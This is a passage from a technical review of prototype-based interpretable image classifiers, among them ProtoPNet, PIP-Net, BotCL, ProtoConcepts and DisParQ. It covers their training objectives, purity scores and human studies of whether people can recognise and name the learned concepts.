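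The model sorted product reviews into ten classes, one for each combination of five product categories and positive or negative sentiment. Removing the auxiliary losses cut accuracy from 41.5% to 28.2%, but both figures come from single runs. In three runs of the full model with different random seeds, accuracy averaged 35.4% with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, so random variation between runs could account for part of the difference.

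The drop also measures accuracy, not whether people can read the channels. Topic and sentiment define the ten classes, so the auxiliary losses give the model extra training on its task and could improve accuracy even if nobody could tell from a pixel's hue what the text was about. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki show how a reader might interpret the colours, but they don't report a test with readers, such as asking people to name the topic and sentiment of new sentences from their pixels.

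## Prototypes of image parts and whether people recognise them

Labelling thousands of photographs with concepts is expensive, and most prototype networks for images learn from class names alone. Their designers hope that each prototype will correspond to a part that people recognise, such as a beak or a wing. Chen and colleagues introduced the bird classifier ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*, and many later designs followed its pattern.

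### One classification, step by step

ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each patch. It compares every patch with every prototype and keeps only each prototype's best match. Ma and colleagues give the score for prototype $p_j$ as

$$s_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the patches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a best match at a squared distance of 0.02 scores 3.9, and one at a squared distance of 2 scores 0.4. The last layer multiplies each score by a weight for each species and adds up the results, so every prototype casts a weighted vote.

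Ma and colleagues show such a vote for a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, using a modified version of the design. Three prototypes that matched the bird's plumage, wings and head scored 3.72, 3.59 and 3.51. Multiplied by weights between 1.04 and 1.05, these scores added 3.91, 3.77 and 3.65 points to the oriole's total of 33.24.

During training, one term draws patches towards the prototypes of their own species and another pushes them away from those of other species. ProtoPNet then projects each prototype onto the training data:

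$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_c}\|z-p_j\|$$

Here $Z_c$ contains all the patch vectors from training photographs of the prototype's species. The projected prototype is an exact copy of one of these vectors, but the picture of that patch can still mislead because each vector draws on a much larger area of the photograph than the patch it stands for (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*).

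ProtoPNet has no bypass, because the last layer receives only the scores. The bottleneck is not narrow, though, since ten prototypes for each of 200 species give it 2,000 channels.

### Why nearby vectors can look different

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of this design with clip art. Two children are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad when it contains neither. A person would want one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. But ProtoPNet's training requires only that happy pictures contain something close to a "happy" prototype, so the network can give the sun and the dog the same vector, and a single prototype then detects both.

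The distance between the two is now zero, although nobody would say they look alike. Distance in the network's space depends on how its layers arrange the vectors, and training arranges them to separate the classes. Like the category of matching colours and shapes in the four-object example, "sun or dog" predicts the answer perfectly but isn't a category people use.

Nauta and colleagues expect such mergers especially when a model has few prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues noticed something similar while preparing their experiments. TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, sorted photographs into seven kinds of cats, dogs and their wild relatives with about 88% accuracy using only seven prototypes, but the regions it matched to them looked very different from the prototypes. This accuracy is possible because a photograph only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six, even if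 it is far from all of them. Davoodi and colleagues give no similarity figures for this case, but it counts against the idea that fewer channels produce clearer concepts.

ProtoPNet can also fail to match images that look alike to people. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the model's three closest prototypes came from other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the closest prototypes was a piece of background from a photograph of another species, though a person would still have recognised the head.

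### How PIP-Net tries to close the gap

PIP-Net divides each patch among its prototypes with a softmax, much as the Prototype Transformer's write gate divides a token among its channels. Before it sees any class names, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. Its designers choose alterations that leave the two copies looking similar to people. If $z'$ and $z''$ are a patch's shares in the two copies, the loss is

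$$-\log(z'\cdot z'')$$

The loss is 0 when both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype (a dot product of 1) and 0.69 when both split it evenly between the same two prototypes (a dot product of 0.5). This favours assigning each patch to one prototype, the same one in both copies. The network could also minimise this loss by assigning every patch in every photograph to a single prototype, so a second term requires each prototype to appear in every batch.

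At this stage, training doesn't push the network to merge the sun and the dog, because it doesn't yet include the information that they lead to the same answer. Class names are added only afterwards, along with a final layer whose weights are mostly zero and never negative. Human judgement affects training through the choice of alterations, which teach the network what to ignore but not which different-looking things people group together.

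In 2023, Nauta and colleagues compared prototypes with annotated bird parts. For each prototype, they took the ten image patches that activated it most strongly and measured how often these contained the centre of the same part.

| Network | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, on the same type of base network | 0.65 |
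| PIP-Net, on a newer base network | 0.93 |

The newer base network accounts for more of the improvement than the training method does. Learning class names also raised PIP-Net's purity, which had been 0.29 on the older base network and 0.60 on the newer one. This is the opposite of what happens with the sun and the dog, probably because bird species differ in their parts, so training on species also helps the network find parts. Some of the rise may come from the last layer discarding poor prototypes.

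Checking ten patches per prototype is a lenient test, but PIP-Net also did well on a stricter one. Nauta and colleagues counted every patch in which a prototype was clearly present on PartImageNet, a more varied collection of animals, vehicles and other objects, and found a purity of 92%. PIP-Net's accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary network.

Later purity scores are much lower. Pardyl and colleagues measured 47% on birds for a version of PIP-Net, but they built it on a different, frozen base network and placed the measuring window differently. Their own method, DisParQ, reached 54.5%. Because the setup changed so much, the lower PIP-Net score doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does show that purity scores from different papers aren't comparable.

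A prototype can have low purity and still be easy to name. Nauta and colleagues mention possible prototypes for "anything bright blue" and for human skin, neither of which corresponds to one part.

### Reducing a photograph to a few yes-or-no answers

In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a much narrower design, the Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL). It reduces an image to the presence or absence of $k$ unlabelled concepts and predicts the class from those $k$ values alone. If a bottleneck without a bypass is enough to produce nameable concepts, BotCL should produce them.

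Each concept has a prototype, which BotCL compares with every position in the image. The result is a map $a$ of where the concept appears, and the concept's value is

$$t=\tanh\Big(\sum_m a_m\Big)$$

which is near 0 if the concept appears nowhere and near 1 if it appears strongly. The training objective has five terms:

$$L=l_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_R l_R+\lambda_{\text{con}}l_{\text{con}}+\lambda_{\text{dis}}l_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_{\text{qua}}l_{\text{qua}}$$

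The first term penalises misclassification, and the last pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The consistency term, $l_{\text{con}}$, makes regions that activate the same concept similar, and the distinctiveness term, $l_{\text{dis}}$, makes the average regions of different concepts dissimilar.

The remaining term, $l_R$, has two versions. For handwritten digits, a decoder must reconstruct the image from the concept values. For photographs, two images of the same class should have the same concepts, and two images of different classes should not. This version scores a pair by counting each present concept as 1 and each absent one as −1, multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding the products. With three concepts, two photographs that agree on all of them score 3, and two that differ on one score 1. If the photographs belong to the same class, the losses are 0.05 and 0.31. If they belong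 to different classes and agree on all three concepts, the loss is 3.05.

None of these terms refers to human categories. The consistency term measures similarity in the network's own space, so a concept that combined the sun and the dog could satisfy it. The version of $l_R$ for photographs also assumes that members of a class share their concepts, and Nauta and colleagues blame this assumption for such mergers.

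With 50 concepts, BotCL was 74.0% accurate on 200 bird species and 79.5% on 200 ImageNet classes, about one percentage point better than an ordinary network in both cases. The bottleneck is not very tight, because 50 yes-or-no values can carry 50 bits and picking one of 200 classes takes only 7.6. The values also aren't strictly yes or no, which allows another form of leakage. Wang and colleagues found that pushing them harder towards 0 and 1 made the results worse, because the exact values also encode information such as how much of the image a concept covers.

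### More concepts gave purer concepts

Wang and colleagues also used artificial images in which they knew which shapes determined the class. Each image contains some of 15 shapes, but only five are relevant, and combinations of those five define 15 classes. They paired each of the five shapes with the concept that covered it best. Completeness measures how well that concept covers its shape, and purity measures whether concepts cover only one shape. The table compares BotCL with k-means, a standard method that groups similar patch vectors without regard to the task.

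| Method | Concepts | Completeness | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 5 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 83.5% |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 99.8% |
| k-means | 5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 65.2% |
| k-means | 15 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 74.7% |

Five concepts would be enough to solve this task perfectly if each stood for one shape, but BotCL's five concepts mixed shapes. Tripling the number of concepts made them much purer, so the narrower bottleneck produced concepts that were harder to name. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger $k$ is better for interpretability.

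Accuracy also fell with five concepts, so training may have got stuck in a poor solution. If it did, the mixing is weak evidence about the effect of narrowness itself. Training also tended to fail when $k$ was too large, so designers have to search for a workable value for each dataset. K-means had the purest concepts but much lower accuracy than BotCL, so the concepts that were easiest to tell apart were not the ones that worked best for the classifier.

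### Choosing a phrase for a concept

Wang and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe BotCL's digit and bird concepts. Participants saw images with the concept's regions highlighted and chose phrases from a prepared list, or "none of them". Twenty people judged each digit concept and 30 judged each bird concept. For comparison, others judged random scribbles and regions that the researchers had marked by hand.

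| Concepts | People who found a phrase | Pairs of answers that agreed | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, marked by hand | 100% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Digits, BotCL | 83% | 58% | 0.20 |
| Digits, scribbles | 12% | 16% | 0.44 |
| Birds, marked by hand | 95% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Birds, BotCL | 87% | 53% | 0.55 |
| Birds, scribbles | 21% | 20% | 0.57 |

The measure in the middle column is close to the one Zettersten and Lupyan used for colour names. For bird images, people agreed about BotCL's concepts almost as often as they agreed about regions that a person had marked. This is the best evidence for nameability among these image studies.

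The last column, which shows how similar the answers were for different concepts, is less encouraging. For birds, BotCL hardly did better than scribbles, and the hand-marked regions did only slightly better than BotCL. People may have agreed on a phrase such as "head" for several concepts, which would be a reasonable description of each but wouldn't distinguish between them.

### A red throat or something broader

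Ma and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity of single patches with a male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet recognised the bird with a prototype that shows a red throat, so "red throat" is the obvious name for the prototype. ProtoConcepts, their own version of the network, shows several patches for each prototype, and its patches for this bird suggested something broader, namely a grey head and the transition to the body, with red or grey on the throat and white on the breast. The example shows how easily one picture could lead to a wrong name, though it doesn't prove that "red throat" was wrong for ProtoPNet, because the two networks were trained separately.

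ProtoConcepts replaces each prototype's single point with a ball. Every patch inside the ball gets the same score, so any training patch inside it is an equally good picture of the prototype. Balls that are too large take in patches with little in common, so one training term keeps them small. Another draws several balls towards each training photograph so that they don't end up empty. In one version, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls with any patches in them, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 balls had patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%.

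To find out whether the extra pictures help, Ma and colleagues showed people explanations for a network's two most likely species and asked which one the network had predicted. People were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts, which shows several pictures for each prototype, and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which shows one. Guessing would give 50%.

### When prototypes collapse onto one region

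ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per species are supposed to cover different parts. Lin and Wright show a case in which six of the ten depict nearly the same wing pattern. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the western grebe's ten prototypes show its neck.

They also reproduced the problem with artificial images of 3D shapes. Each class had two shapes that appeared in no other class, and they hoped that ProtoPNet would learn one prototype for each shape. Instead, the two prototypes for each class were similar. Either shape is enough to identify the class, so detecting the second adds no information about the answer. A person would want to know about both shapes, but the training objective does not reward the network for learning the second.

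Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, blame a tendency called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier compresses the vectors of each class towards their average, $\mu_c$. If all the patches of a class lie near one point, each of its prototypes fits best at that point too:

$$p_{c,k}\to\mu_c\quad\text{for every }k$$

Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles, so they can't coincide, and learns how many to use for each class. This constraint alone doesn't determine what each prototype represents, because rotating all of them together can leave the overall match unchanged. The same kind of ambiguity underlies the theorem by Locatello and colleagues about size and brightness. AMP therefore adds two penalties that confine each prototype to a small region and keep those regions apart.

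On birds, AMP was 88.4% accurate, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet on the same base network. AMP's consistency score, which measures how reliably a prototype picks out the same part, was 76.8, compared with 56.0 for ProtoPNet. Without the right-angle constraint, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2% and its consistency to 65.0. The constraint evidently helps, but AMP still beat ProtoPNet without it, so the other changes must contribute too.

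Lin and Wright's network has ten attention heads, which can each learn to detect something different, and pairs each head with one prototype per species. They score the prototypes' diversity from 0 to 1, based on how little the prototypes overlap and how evenly they cover the annotated parts. The score rose from 0.15 for ProtoPNet to 0.28 with the paired heads, and to 0.43 when they also penalised prototypes that responded to the background. The penalty raised the score slightly more than the paired heads did, but it requires an outline of the bird in each training photograph.

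### Clear prototypes, poor matches

Distinct prototypes may still mean little to people. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people the prototypes for ten everyday ImageNet classes and asked which class each set belonged to. The participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes shared by all classes in a decision tree. But they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. Both can be true because one clear picture in a set is enough to pick the right class out of ten, and some of ProtoPNet's prototypes for "snowmobile", for example, show the whole vehicle.

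Davoodi and colleagues tested separately three questions that this kind of game combines. They used images of birds, cars and the seven kinds of cats and dogs. In the first test, people saw pairs of prototypes and could accept one, both or neither as a clear part of the subject. In the second, they judged in the same way whether a prototype looked like the region the network had matched to it in a new photograph. In the third, they saw the network's ten strongest matches and guessed its answer.

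| Network | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that looked similar | Answers people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column is the most damaging, because people accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. If someone names a prototype "head" from a clear picture of a head, the name is wrong whenever the network matches that prototype to a paw. Davoodi and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues that similarity in the network's space doesn't agree with human judgement. TesNet has this problem even though it encourages right angles between the prototypes of a class, so remedies for collapse won't necessarily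 fix it.

The favourable results in the last column are weak evidence that people understood the pictures. Each match came with a code number for its class and a confidence level, so participants could often find the answer by adding up the votes for each class. The test also left out photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes didn't lead to the network's usual answer. For ProtoPool, the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reach that answer in only 12% of its decisions.

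### Birds, cars and a more varied dataset

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues presented in October 2026, learns 1,024 prototypes from photographs without class names or text. It uses at most 16 prototypes per image and assigns each image location to exactly one. Pardyl and colleagues compared it with PIP-Net and with CFM, which is built on a network trained on images and text together.

Each of the 120 participants answered 42 questions. For half, they rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a set of patches showed the same feature. The other half, described earlier, asked them to find a prototype's region in a new photograph or choose "none of the above". The table shows how often they chose the right region. Guessing would give 25% at most.

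| Method | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| PIP-Net | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| CFM | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |

DisParQ and PIP-Net were practically equal on birds, but DisParQ was 16 percentage points ahead on PartImageNet. In the consistency ratings, however, DisParQ's biggest lead was on birds, and all three methods had similarly low ratings on PartImageNet. People could therefore often find the right region for concepts that they hadn't rated as very consistent. A lizard's leg looks different from a dog's, which might lower the rating without making the leg hard to find.

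The differences between datasets call for some caution because each method supplied only 21 prototypes for each type of question, or about seven per dataset. The 120 participants make the results for those prototypes more precise, but seven other prototypes might have given a different ranking.

### Recognising a part and naming it

The region-finding test is better evidence that prototypes are coherent than that they are nameable, because people can match patterns they have no word for. Ma and colleagues give the example of mammography, where a network might respond to a type of breast tissue that is hard to describe and has no established term. A radiologist might learn to spot it in new images without being able to tell a colleague what it is.

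Annotated parts don't settle the question either. DisParQ did worst on close-ups in which an animal's head filled the frame. It divided the head into a snout, eyes, ears and fur, which all have ordinary English names, but the dataset has a single label, "head", so the benchmark counted the finer division as an error.

Of these studies, only BotCL's asked people to put concepts into words, and it gave them the words to choose from. No participant wrote a name that someone else then applied to new images. (Prototype-Grounded Concept Models start from the names instead, and only have to show that the pictures fit them.)

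A good name might cover only part of what a prototype contributes. DisParQ records which concept appears in each place and separately stores a short code for how it looks there. Removing those codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. "Wheel" may be the right name for a concept, but the model also uses information about what kind of wheel it is.
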